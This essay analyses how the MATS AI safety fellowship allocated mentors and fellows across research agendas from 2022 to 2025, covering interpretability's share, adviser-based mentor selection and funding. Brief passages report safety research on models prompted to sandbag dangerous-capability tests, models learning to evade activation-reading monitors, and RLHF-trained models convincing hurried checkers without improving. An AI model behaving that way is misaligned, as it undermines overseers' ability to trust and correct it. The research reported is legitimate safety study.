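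Hoogland's case shows that fellows do not always carry on their mentor's agenda. Two of Hubinger's other fellows also moved toward interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability while in his stream in winter 2022-23, before founding Apollo Research. Nina Panickssery, who joined the stream in summer 2023, wrote a prize-winning paper on steering Meta's Llama 2 by changing its internal activity, a method that Turner's stream had helped pioneer. She later mentored in several MATS and SPAR cohorts. Because interpretability drew in people whose mentor mainly worked on something else, the number of people able to teach it could grow faster than it would have through the interpretability streams alone.

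Former fellows also mentored outside MATS. Bloom, one of the three fellows on the paper with Conmy, later mentored at LASR, another AI safety research programme. A large MATS stream could therefore give other programmes more interpretability mentors the following year.

This process was still a minor source of mentors in early 2024. At least two of the 16 new mentors in winter 2023-24, Hoogland and Asa Cooper Stickland, had been fellows the previous winter. According to MATS, Cooper Stickland's work as a fellow included a paper on how to measure whether a model understands its own situation. Several of the other new mentors were established researchers whom MATS had recruited from universities and companies. The information about careers here comes largely from MATS's and its mentors' accounts of successful alumni, which leave out the fellows who never wanted to mentor or never had the chance.

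Mentoring also makes existing mentors more willing to take people on. Mentors in the winter 2023-24 cohort estimated, on average, that MATS had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. One expected to take two or three interns the following summer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, and might have felt confident taking only one or two without MATS.

### Were large streams peculiar to interpretability?

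Nanda's is the only well-documented stream of eight or more fellows under one mentor, and the other two prominent interpretability mentors seem to have had much smaller groups. Turner had four fellows in summer 2024, which was the average for a stream a year earlier. Lee Sharkey had four co-authors on a 2023 paper about sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, but MATS credits only one of them, Hoagy Cunningham, as its fellow. Sharkey's paper from the winter 2023-24 cohort also has one fellow, Jordan Taylor. Sharkey may have had other fellows who worked on something else, so these papers give only a minimum count.

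The evidence on mentors in other agendas is even thinner, because MATS's retrospectives do not break down stream sizes by mentor.

| Mentor | Main subject at MATS | Evidence of stream size |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Mechanistic interpretability | 10 fellows in winter 2023-24, 8 in summer 2025 |
| Alex Turner | Interpretability and model editing | 4 in summer 2024 |
| Lee Sharkey | Mechanistic interpretability | At least 1 in winter 2023-24 |
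| Evan Hubinger | Deceptive AI | At least 2 in winter 2022-23 |
| Ethan Perez | Oversight and robustness | More than one in autumn 2023, no total |
| Owain Evans | Evaluations | No figure, but four papers from summer 2023 |

Paper counts are a poor measure of how many fellows were in a mentor's stream, because a mentor can write several papers with the same two fellows or supervise six fellows who publish nothing.

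The summer 2022 cohort provides better evidence, although nobody has published its streams. With 31 fellows among seven mentors, at least one mentor must have had five or more. None of the six mentors named in that year's call was on Ryan Kidd's later list of people working on interpretability. If all six took part, then either one of them had at least five fellows or the unnamed seventh had at least seven. The first is more likely, so someone outside interpretability probably ran a stream of five or more before Nanda joined MATS.

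Researchers working on other agendas later formed large groups by pooling their streams. In MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, mentors share one application and often supervise projects together. Their subjects include control, scalable oversight, security and some work on models' internal workings. MATS also lists Perez in a team stream at Anthropic. A pooled stream can grow very large by adding mentors, without any one of them taking many fellows, whereas the size of Nanda's stream depended on how much time he was willing to give.

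Large streams were therefore not unique to interpretability, and most interpretability mentors did not have one. Nanda's methods may still have suited interpretability better than some other subjects. The sprint works only if two newcomers can get a meaningful result in two weeks, and much of mechanistic interpretability at the time used small models that needed little compute to study. For example, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Bloom examined every attention head, a basic component of a language model, in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Newcomers could also choose from Nanda's published list of open problems.

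A mentor in agent foundations would find it harder to write such a list, or to tell after two weeks which pairs were doing well. But Perez, Evans and others who ran experiments on language models could probably have used a similar process. Nanda's choice to spend so much time mentoring seems to have mattered at least as much as his subject. He has since become more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more practical work, but he still takes large groups.

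## Winter 2023-24: interpretability reaches 44% of fellows' research

About 28 of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort worked on interpretability. No other agenda had more than about 11 fellows. Ryan Kidd gave percentages of fellows' research for five agendas in the comments under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. The table converts these percentages into numbers of fellows.

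| Agenda | Share of fellows' research | Approximate fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 28 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 11 |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8% | 5 |
| Formal verification | 3% | 2 |
| Everything else | 10% | 6 |

The conversion is rough because no whole number of fellows out of 63 rounds to 18%. Eleven fellows would be 17%, and 12 would be 19%. Kidd may have split some fellows between agendas or used a slightly different total.

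The interpretability projects varied. According to MATS, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski worked with Nanda on transcoders, which imitate one layer of a language model using many more units. Only a few of these units are active at once, which makes it easier to follow what each one contributes. Niels uit de Bos, working with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, took three published explanations of how a model performs a task and searched for inputs on which they failed. Two failed even on ordinary inputs. Outside interpretability, Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter showed that they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on harmless ones.

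### Three measures of one cohort

The cohort finished with a two-day symposium of ten-minute talks, and interpretability took up the whole first day. Rocket and colleagues counted 52% of the talks as interpretability and 37% as mechanistic interpretability. These figures do not contradict Kidd's 44%, which is a share of fellows' research.

Nanda's ten fellows account for only five talks if each pair presented together, which probably lowered interpretability's share of talks. Something else must have more than made up for this. Fellows in other agendas may also have presented in groups, and some talks on other subjects probably featured interpretability methods. For example, the fellow Thomas Kwa and several co-authors used mechanistic interpretability to prove guarantees about a small model's accuracy. A talk on that work would feature interpretability, but someone assigning each fellow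 to a single agenda could reasonably have put Kwa under formal verification.

The gap between 52% and 37% comes from the narrower definition of mechanistic interpretability. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a later description of several streams, Nanda says that rigorous understanding matters a great deal in this kind of work, even when the questions are very narrow.

Three of the winter mentors, Erik Jenner, Stephen Casper and Jessica Rumbelow, offered something broader. MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability* describes their plans:

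- Jenner was interested in explaining more complex behaviour less precisely, and in detecting when a model's internal activity is abnormal without a person having to understand it.
- Casper proposed removing whole areas of knowledge from a model, such as bioengineering, and making models forget risky behaviour that their intended use does not require.
- Rumbelow wanted methods that work on any model, including ones that treat it as a black box. She argued that even a perfect description of every circuit would not let people confidently predict a model's overall behaviour.

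Some of this research would not count as interpretability under a strict definition. Black-box methods do not examine a model's internal workings, and Casper's projects were as much about changing models as explaining them. A stricter count might put interpretability below 44%, but the difference can't be calculated without a list of the projects and Kidd's classification of each.

### How much one stream added

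Nanda's ten fellows made up 16% of the cohort and about 36% of its interpretability fellows. Without them, interpretability would have had 18 of 53 fellows, or 34%. But that comparison exaggerates the effect of his stream's size, because it also removes an interpretability mentor. If Nanda had taken about 2.4 fellows, the average for the other 22 mentors, interpretability would have had about 37%. The unusual size of his stream therefore added about seven percentage points to interpretability's share. Interpretability would still have been by far the largest agenda without those points.

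It is harder to say whether interpretability streams in general were larger than average, because nobody has published a full list of interpretability mentors. In the comments, one mentor estimated that about eight of the 23 mentors worked on mechanistic interpretability but didn't name them. Adding the three concept-based mentors gives about 11, though the eight may already include some of them.

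MATS gives two totals for mentors, 20 and 23, which adds to the uncertainty. Rocket and colleagues name 23 people, four of whom (Asa Cooper Stickland, Julian Michael, Shi Feng and David Rein) mentored as a team from New York University's Alignment Research Group. Counting the team as one mentor would give 20, which may explain the difference, although MATS does not say so.

The share formula gives quite different results depending on these choices. Every row of the table assumes that 28 of the 63 fellows worked on interpretability, and the last row also assumes that none of the New York team is among the eight.

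| Who counts | Interpretability's share of mentors | Average interpretability stream | Average of all streams | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 23 mentors | 35% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| 11 of 23 mentors | 48% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| 8 of 20, with the New York team as one | 40% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.11 |

If interpretability had eight mentors, its share of fellows was higher than its share of mentors because its streams were larger than average. If it had 11, its streams were slightly smaller than average, even including Nanda's, and the number of mentors explains the whole 44%. The other ten interpretability mentors would then have averaged only 1.8 fellows each, compared with 2.9 for mentors in other agendas. The evidence therefore shows that Nanda took a large group, but not that interpretability mentors as a whole did.

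### Why interpretability grew after the summer

Mechanistic interpretability featured in a fifth of the closing talks in summer 2023 and in 37% the following winter. Over the same period, its share of mentors rose from 13–20% to about 35%. The two increases are similar, so the growth probably came mainly from a change in who was mentoring.

Only seven of the winter's 23 mentors had mentored at MATS before, and three of those (Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Alex Turner) worked on interpretability. Of the five summer mentors who worked on evaluations and demonstrations, only Evan Hubinger and Jeffrey Ladish returned.

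Two of the other three, Owain Evans and Ethan Perez, had been expected back. The call for applicants, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24!*, names them along with Buck Shlegeris, who works on control, but none of them is among the final 23 mentors. Rumbelow, David Lindner, Jérémy Scheurer and Andy Zou mentored although the call did not name them.

The absence of Evans, Perez and Shlegeris may have mattered almost as much as the size of Nanda's stream. With average-sized streams, the three would have had about eight fellows in total. MATS could not afford a larger cohort, so those places would have come from other mentors. If each of the other mentors had given up the same proportion of their places, interpretability's share would have fallen from 44% to about 39%.

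The retrospective includes no reasons for the three absences. Competition for mentors may have contributed, because Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two research programmes that winter. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored in another programme.

### Money, mentors and applicants

The mentor list explains much of the mix of research, but the number of places MATS granted, rather than mentors' caps, limited the size of most streams. According to Rocket and colleagues, some mentors reached their cap, but most received fewer places than they had asked for.

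That limit was financial. MATS had lowered the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after former fellows said in a survey that they would have taken part for an average of $13.50. The cut made room for about 18 more fellows. Without it, the cohort would have had about 45, fewer than the previous summer.

Even with its shortage of money, MATS could choose how to divide the places, and it could have given Nanda's stream, the largest, fewer. If it had offered him four places instead of ten and given the other six to mentors outside interpretability, 22 of the 63 fellows would have worked on interpretability. That is 35%, the share Kidd was aiming for in the next cohort. If the six places had instead gone to other mentors in proportion to the fellows they already had, the share would have been about 38%.

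Mentors could probably have filled the six places easily, since so many wanted more fellows. It is less clear whether the change would have been an improvement, because Nanda had already tested his fellows in training, while 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS.

The organisers divided the places according to the value of each mentor's next fellow. They knew that this value depends partly on the other mentors, because a mentor usually adds less when several others already work on something similar. But they said they relied on simplifications because finding the best combination of mentors was too hard. They described comparing one mentor's next fellow with another's, and mentioned no limit on the total number of places for any research agenda. Reasonable decisions about individual mentors could therefore have produced an overall mix that nobody would have chosen.

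Interpretability's share may also reflect what applicants wanted to study. Kidd posted a chart of the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 prospective mentors, and wrote that interpretability drew the most interest from both groups.

Using the chart to explain the winter 2023-24 cohort has two problems. The chart covers people who applied for summer 2024 or winter 2024-25, whereas the 63 fellows in that cohort came from a separate group of 429 applicants. Applicants' interests also depend on what a programme already offers, since someone who wants to work with Nanda has a good reason to apply to MATS, while someone who wants to study governance may apply elsewhere.

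Applicants would have directly determined the mix of research only if many streams had run out of suitable people, and there is little sign that this happened. Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who narrowly missed a place as generally quite talented. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors, so a few streams may have been short of good applicants, but the retrospective does not give the rates by agenda.

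Applicants could still have influenced the mix indirectly. If interpretability had more excellent applicants than other agendas, adding a fellow there would often have been worth more than adding one elsewhere, and MATS would have given interpretability more places under its rule. From outside, that would look the same as MATS choosing to favour interpretability, or to favour experienced mentors who happened to work on it. Telling these explanations apart would require each mentor's cap, the number of places granted and the number of applicants the mentor would have accepted. MATS has not published these figures for this cohort.

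The evidence is enough to reject the simplest version of the supply explanation, in which MATS gave each mentor as many fellows as they were willing to take. In summer 2023 the organisers had hardly any spare mentors to choose between. In winter 2023-24 most mentors wanted more places than the organisers could give them, so the organisers had a real choice about the mix of agendas.

### The debate under the retrospective

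In May 2024, a commenter named Akash, who worked in AI policy, started a long discussion of what MATS was preparing its fellows to do. Before a careers fair, 23 fellows had listed the organisations they most wanted to see there, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash doubted that most fellows could do the most good at these companies, and suggested government AI safety institutes, the evaluation organisation METR or new projects instead.

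Kidd replied that the preference came mostly from what the fellows were studying. Most worked on interpretability (44%) or oversight and control (17%), areas where AI companies had some of the world's leading teams. He also warned against reading too much into the survey, which had asked which organisations should attend the fair. He added that fellows generally seemed to favour careers at government institutes and evaluation organisations, but preferred to continue with their current research agenda. He thought this might be unsurprising, since they had been strongly selected to work on it.

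On that last point, Akash argued that fellows' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process" and that MATS could change them. It could choose more governance mentors and admit more people who wanted to work with them, as another fellowship, ERA, had done. Akash also suspected that while some people want to join AI companies because they like the research there, others take up that research because they want the jobs.

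Nanda defended the fellows' preferences, though he said he was obviously biased as a Google DeepMind employee. He thought that whoever builds highly capable AI should have an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models. Most fellows were also early in their careers, and he expected them to learn more on a company's alignment team, especially about engineering. For those in interpretability, he considered Anthropic's team a fantastic option and hoped his own was a decent one. He was sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding organisations.

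These are good reasons for an interpretability fellow to apply to Anthropic, but they don't explain why so many fellows were in interpretability, which was what Akash was questioning. Akash answered that MATS selected both the mentors and the fellows, and probably gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. In a separate exchange about the next cohort's mentors, Nanda pointed out that counting fellows was much more informative than counting mentors, because the number of fellows per mentor varied so much. He gave his own ten fellows as an example.

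Kidd's main defence was that MATS had tried to find governance mentors and mostly failed. In winter 2022-23 it had supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but both declined to take fellows beyond the training phase. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again for winter 2023-24 with little success. For the next two cohorts, it approached 25 people and received seven further expressions of interest.

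He suggested two reasons for the difficulty. Several governance fellowships were already making good use of the available mentors. Some researchers may also have been put off by MATS's links to the alignment field and to Berkeley's rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and the long-term future. Akash agreed that some of these reasons might make governance mentors harder to find.

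This record supports Kidd on governance, since MATS could not give governance researchers more places when hardly any were willing to mentor. The shortage of governance mentors is a much weaker explanation for interpretability's 44% share. MATS could have reduced that share without finding any governance mentors, because it already had mentors working on evaluations, oversight and other technical agendas, and most of its mentors had asked for more fellows than they received.

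Another commenter argued that funders had been favouring the kind of research that AI companies can do, and that this had influenced who applied to MATS. If so, applicants' interests partly reflected earlier funding decisions, and the chart of 1,331 applicants cannot show what newcomers would have wanted to study under different funding.

### The organisers' verdict

The organisers had conceded part of the criticism before Akash made it. In the retrospective, Rocket and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" and noted that it made up 37% of talks. Their summary announced a shift away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

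They objected to the balance of the cohort, which their own decisions about mentors and places had helped to produce. They did not say what share of interpretability would have been right, criticise any interpretability project or suggest that Nanda's stream was too large, and they acknowledged that would-be fellows and mentors were still strongly interested in the subject. For the next cohort, they planned to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability when choosing mentors and allocating fellows, and to make more room for evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

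## 2024 and 2025: MATS changes how it chooses mentors

For summer 2024, MATS planned to cut interpretability's share of fellows' research from 44% to 35% and raise the share for oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Evaluations and demonstrations would stay almost level at 17%, and governance, agent foundations and other small agendas would still share the remaining 21%. Kidd gave these targets in the comments under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, and said they reflected both the available mentors and MATS's research priorities.

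The cohort was also growing, to about 90 fellows according to MATS, so interpretability's share could fall even if its number of fellows didn't. At 35%, interpretability would have had about 32 fellows, four more than the previous winter, while the number in oversight and control would have more than doubled. Kidd's June 2024 talk, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, listed 39 streams by track, which can be used to calculate how large the streams had to be to meet the targets.

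| Agenda | Fellows in winter 2023-24 | Target for summer 2024 | Fellows at that share of 90 | Streams listed | Fellows needed per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28 | 35% | 32 | 13 | 2.4 |
| Oversight and control | 11 | 27% | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 11 | 17% | 15 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Everything else | 13 | 21% | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |

Interpretability had a third of the streams, so it would have come close to its target if its streams were of typical size. Oversight and control had 21% of the streams and needed an average of three fellows in each to reach 27%. That would have been unusual, because the median fellow that summer shared a mentor with one other person, according to MATS. Interpretability therefore probably ended up near 35%, and oversight and control may well have fallen short of 27%.

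Part of the correction came from mentors who had been missing the previous winter. The summer list has Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris under oversight and control, and Owain Evans under evaluations. MATS also had some choice by then, with 60 mentor applications for about 40 streams.

MATS had promised "fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors" in its retrospective, but their number seems to have gone up. One mentor counted 11 out of 39, compared with about eight out of 23 in the winter. The count of 11 leaves out several mentors who studied models' internal workings more broadly. The share of mechanistic interpretability mentors still fell, from 35% to 28%, because MATS added more mentors in other subjects.

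The summer's work on oversight included a paper by the fellow Jiaxin Wen, with Perez, Shi Feng and others. They tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. On a question-answering task and a programming task, this training made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check, but no better at the tasks.

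### More mentors than places

For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they expected to take 223 fellows, but MATS planned for 80. Eighteen months earlier, it had turned away only about two prospective mentors.

The average mentor applicant wanted 2.6 fellows and would have received 0.9 if MATS had given everyone the same fraction of their request. This would have been impractical, so MATS had to accept some applicants and reject others, and it needed a way to compare them.

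A surplus of mentors lets an organiser change the mix of agendas only if enough of them work outside the largest one. Interpretability, the largest, had 24 mentor applicants, and the other tracks had 62. (The published figures by track add up to 86, one short of the total.) If applicants in every track wanted 2.6 fellows on average, those 62 would have taken about 160, twice the size of the cohort, so MATS could have filled every place without accepting any interpretability mentors.

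One commenter, who had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to supervise anyone, called the number of applicants "wild". MATS's recruiting explains some of the growth. In 2026, Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS had asked experts which researchers it should work with, and had then approached those people and others. The experts who judged the applicants had therefore also helped decide who applied.

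### Twelve advisers

Kidd had chosen the mentors for the first full cohort in 2022 mostly from researchers whose writing had influenced him and people working around the same Berkeley office. He told Haimes that he came to see this as a very arbitrary way to influence the future of AI safety, especially once MATS had funding for 60 people. He wanted the field's equivalent of the best expert forecasters, and modelled the panel partly on the specialists MATS's main funder consulted.

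MATS had already begun to rely more on outside opinion. Its list of questions about prospective mentors for winter 2023-24 included one that was not on the previous summer's list, about what trusted experts thought of the person and their agenda. The adviser system turned this into a formal procedure, which MATS described in detail for winter 2024-25:

1. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12. They came from research non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmakers.
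2. Mentors applied with details of their field, their experience, their possible projects and the number of fellows they expected to take.
3. Advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in fields they knew. They could also recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows for each, say how confident they were, declare conflicts of interest and add notes. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three.
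4. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some people between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it thought its sample of advisers might be biased.
5. It set the size of each stream from the advisers' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former fellows.

This left much to MATS's judgement. Suppose an interpretability applicant receives ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 6. The average is 7, so MATS would normally accept them. Now suppose an agent foundations applicant receives 5, 5 and 6 from people in other fields and 8 from the panel's only specialist in the subject. The average is 6, but MATS might well accept this applicant too, because it paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. An interpretability applicant with the same average would have a much weaker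 case.

MATS chose the cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to fit its 80 places, so with a larger budget it might have accepted people whom the same advisers had rated lower.

MATS later accepted a very prominent researcher who expressed interest after it had expected to finish choosing mentors. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it gave extra places to others and accepted more people from its waiting list, again considering both ratings and diversity. It still ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its plan. Although there were nearly three times as many requests as places, the size of the cohort depended partly on how many fellows each mentor would take.

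MATS kept the system as the number of applicants grew. Kidd told Haimes that 30 advisers reviewed 275 would-be mentors for a later summer cohort. MATS used the advisers' ratings alone to accept roughly the top 10% and reject the bottom 40%. For the half in between, it used past performance where it had a record, and a list of agendas it thought deserved a boost.

### What happened to interpretability

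Interpretability had the most applicants of any track in winter 2024-25 and the lowest acceptance rate. The table's figures come from MATS, except the acceptance rates and average stream sizes, which are calculated from those figures.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
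| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability accounted for 28% of applicants but only 18% of mentors. Its seven mentors had larger streams than average, so it made up 23% of fellows. The averages do not show whether this was due to one large stream, such as Nanda's, or several that were slightly larger than average.

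If MATS had still accepted 38 mentors but had chosen them from each track in proportion to its applicants, interpretability would have had 10.6 mentors instead of seven. If the average stream size in each track had stayed the same, those mentors would have had about 27 of 78 fellows, or 35%. The extra mentors might have taken fewer fellows each than the seven whom MATS accepted, but even with two each, interpretability would have had about 33%.

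Interpretability's share fell from 44% to 23% in a year. On this estimate, the selection accounted for about 12 percentage points of that fall, and a broader set of applicants and changes in stream sizes accounted for the other nine. This split is approximate because the 44% is based on what fellows worked on, while the 23% is based on their mentor's track.

Unlike the plan for the summer, this reduced the number of interpretability fellows as well as their share of the cohort. The number fell from about 28 in winter 2023-24 to 18, even though the cohort had grown by 14.

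It is less certain that the advisers thought interpretability mattered less than other agendas. They were rating individual people, and interpretability's applicants may have been less experienced on average. Or the advisers may have rated those applicants as highly as anyone else, and MATS may have used its discretion over ratings between 5 and 7 to favour other subjects. Chance could also have contributed. If acceptance had nothing to do with track, interpretability would have received seven mentors or fewer about one time in 15. The ratings for each track would help distinguish these explanations, but MATS has released only totals.

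Still, the results moved in the directions MATS had announced after winter 2023-24. Oversight and control had six fewer applicants than interpretability but four more mentors. Deliberate choice most likely explains at least part of the change. By the definitions used here, this cohort was much closer to priority-driven allocation than any before it.

### The search for governance mentors

MATS could cut the number of interpretability places within a few months because it controlled them. Adding governance places took much longer, since MATS first had to find people willing to supervise the work, and its attempts since winter 2022-23 had mostly failed.

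The first real improvement in the supply of governance mentors came in summer 2024. In their retrospective, Rocket and colleagues promised at least two mentors in technical governance, the technical side of making and enforcing rules for AI. Kidd soon counted four governance mentors, or six with Matija Franklin and Philip Moreira Tomei, who worked mainly on value alignment. Lisa Thiergart, a mentor in the governance track, was a former MATS fellow, so the programme had helped to produce a mentor in a subject where it struggled to recruit them.

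Kidd said that the supply of mentors was "clearly a limiting constraint" and that funding was not holding back the plans for that summer. MATS contacted the research organisation RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to offer support. It also considered formats that would appeal to governance researchers who did not want to be associated with the alignment or rationalist communities. Kidd said MATS would expand the governance part of the winter cohort if more governance mentors came forward.

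More mentors did come forward in governance and strategy, where 15 applied for winter 2024-25 and MATS accepted six. Those six supervised eight fellows, about 10% of the cohort. If MATS had accepted all 15 and each had supervised 1.3 fellows, the average for the six, governance and strategy would have had 20 fellows, or roughly a quarter of a cohort the same size.

A shortage of willing mentors therefore explains why MATS had so little governance research in 2023, but not why governance was still at 10% in winter 2024-25. Some of the nine rejected applicants may have had ratings too low for MATS to accept in any subject. The six who got in may also have wanted only one or two fellows each. But MATS accepted 40% of governance applicants, slightly below the average for all tracks, so there is no sign that it relaxed its standards to build up the subject.

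It is also unclear how much of the increase in applicants was due to MATS's efforts. In the discussion under the retrospective, Akash had pointed to a surge of interest among policymakers and to the new government AI safety institutes. Governance researchers might have become easier to recruit even if MATS had sent fewer invitations.

### Who the advisers were

Rocket and colleagues had said that an advisory board would make MATS accountable to more people. But when MATS published its account of the new system, it withheld the advisers' names and gave only the kinds of organisation they worked for and how many worked on each subject.

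A commenter objected that these totals were almost useless for deciding whether to trust the choices. The commenter argued that people could learn little about an adviser's judgement from knowing that the adviser had worked at an AI company or was interested in control. The commenter wanted names, which would also let outsiders hold someone responsible.

MATS replied that it had promised the advisers anonymity so they could be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The quality of the process then depended on the editors, in this case MATS's staff and main funders. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review was a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already did this. Only a minority of the people who recommended its grants were named publicly, but the commenter thought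 even a few names helped.

MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, and the other two asked to remain anonymous. Six of the ten were on its list of mentors for summer 2024: Nanda, Sharkey and Lawrence Chan under interpretability, Perez and Shlegeris under oversight and control, and Marius Hobbhahn under evaluations. The other four were Michael Aird, Lewis Hammond, Alex Lawsen and Adam Gleave.

Some of the people who supervised MATS fellows also helped choose the other mentors, an overlap that can be seen from the names but not from the totals. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where many of the people best able to judge a mentor are mentors themselves.

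MATS did not count advisers' ratings of themselves, and advisers had to declare other conflicts. They could still influence the mix of subjects through their ratings of other applicants in their own subject. With four reviews per applicant, an adviser who raised or lowered a rating by two points would change the average by half a point. That could decide the outcome for an applicant whose average was close to 7, but would not be enough to get a weak applicant selected.

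The direction of any such bias is also unclear. Nanda might have rated interpretability researchers generously because he thought the subject important, or harshly because he knew its weaknesses and had high standards. The results show no simple pattern. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, and six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate, and oversight and control had the highest.

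The bigger risk may be the views the advisers had in common. Only one worked on agent foundations and only two on cooperative AI. A mentor whose approach none of the 12 found promising could score below 5, where MATS's allowance for diversity would not normally help. Publishing the advisers' names lets outsiders see who is missing, but it does not solve this problem. For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisers and added five more, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who had both mentored fellows on cooperation between AI systems.

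### Summer 2025

The number of mentor applicants rose again, to 115. The cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS (2025), so about half of the applicants were accepted if all the mentors came from that pool.

MATS did not say what share of that summer's fellows were in each track, but it listed the cohort's 71 research posters with their contributors, mentors and tracks. The posters have 88 different contributors, ten fewer than the number of fellows. The table counts each person once.

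| Track | Share of fellows, winter 2024-25 | Posters, summer 2025 | People named on posters | Share of people named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 31% | 21 | 30 | 34% |
| Evaluations | 22% | 14 | 17 | 19% |
| Interpretability | 23% | 11 | 16 | 18% |
| Agency | 13% | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| Governance and strategy | 10% | 8 | 8 | 9% |
| Security | no such track | 8 | 8 | 9% |

Interpretability's share seems to have fallen further, but some of the change comes from how MATS sorted the work. The summer list assigns a track to each project instead of each mentor, so one mentor's fellows can appear in several tracks. Joe Benton's fellows, for example, had posters in evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control.

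Several projects outside the interpretability track also used interpretability methods. One evaluations project found how language models represent themselves internally, then altered that representation to change how often they referred to themselves. An oversight and control project studied whether models could learn to evade monitors that read their internal activity. Interpretability's share would be higher than 18% under the rule Rocket and colleagues used in winter 2023-24, which counted every talk that featured interpretability.

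The new security track also makes the governance figures harder to compare. Thiergart and Mauricio Baker were governance mentors in summer 2024. A year later, Thiergart's fellow was in the security track, working on standards to protect AI companies from attacks by governments, and Baker had one fellow in each track. Governance and security together had 18% of the people named, but many of the security projects were purely technical.

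The posters show that interpretability still depended on Nanda, who mentored eight of its 16 fellows, compared with ten of about 28 in winter 2023-24. If he had taken only as many fellows as the average mentor, interpretability would have had about 12% of the people named instead of 18%. That difference of about six percentage points was almost as large as before, even though the advisers and MATS had greatly reduced interpretability's share of the programme.

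## What funders did, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has been the largest known funder of MATS in every period with public figures. It could have pressed MATS to reduce the share of fellows working on interpretability, but its published grant descriptions contain no sign that it did.

### Who paid for MATS

Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the MATS trial in 2021 and about $1.0 million for the first full cohort in summer 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *April 2023* (2023), lists another $316,000 for MATS in June 2022.

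For the next few cohorts, Open Philanthropy split its support between two charities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) handled MATS's money until MATS became independent in 2024, and AI Safety Support paid fellows' stipends. For winter 2022-23, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $2,047,268. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, lists $1,538,000 for AI Safety Support.

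Funding for summer 2023 was much lower. BERI received $428,942, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* by Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840. For the following winter, BERI received $2,641,368, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, and Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631.

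In 2024 the funder paid for two cohorts at once, giving $3,382,029 to MATS (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) and $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support (Open Philanthropy, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). The table combines these grants but leaves out separate grants for research expenses and for fellows who stayed on after the main programme.

| Cohort | Open Philanthropy grants | Fellows | Grants per fellow |
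|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $1.01 million | 31 | $33,000 |
| Winter 2022-23 | $3.59 million | 58 | $62,000 |
| Summer 2023 | $1.67 million | 60 | $28,000 |
| Winter 2023-24 | $3.37 million | 63 | $54,000 |
| Summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 | $5.76 million | 167 | $35,000 |

The last column does not show what each fellow cost, because other donors also contributed and some grants covered more than one cohort. In its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, MATS mentioned an Open Philanthropy grant for 12 months of running costs, which may be part of the November 2023 total. Still, Open Philanthropy gave less than half as much for the summer 2023 cohort as for the previous winter's, which was nearly the same size. This drop fits MATS's complaint that it was short of money.

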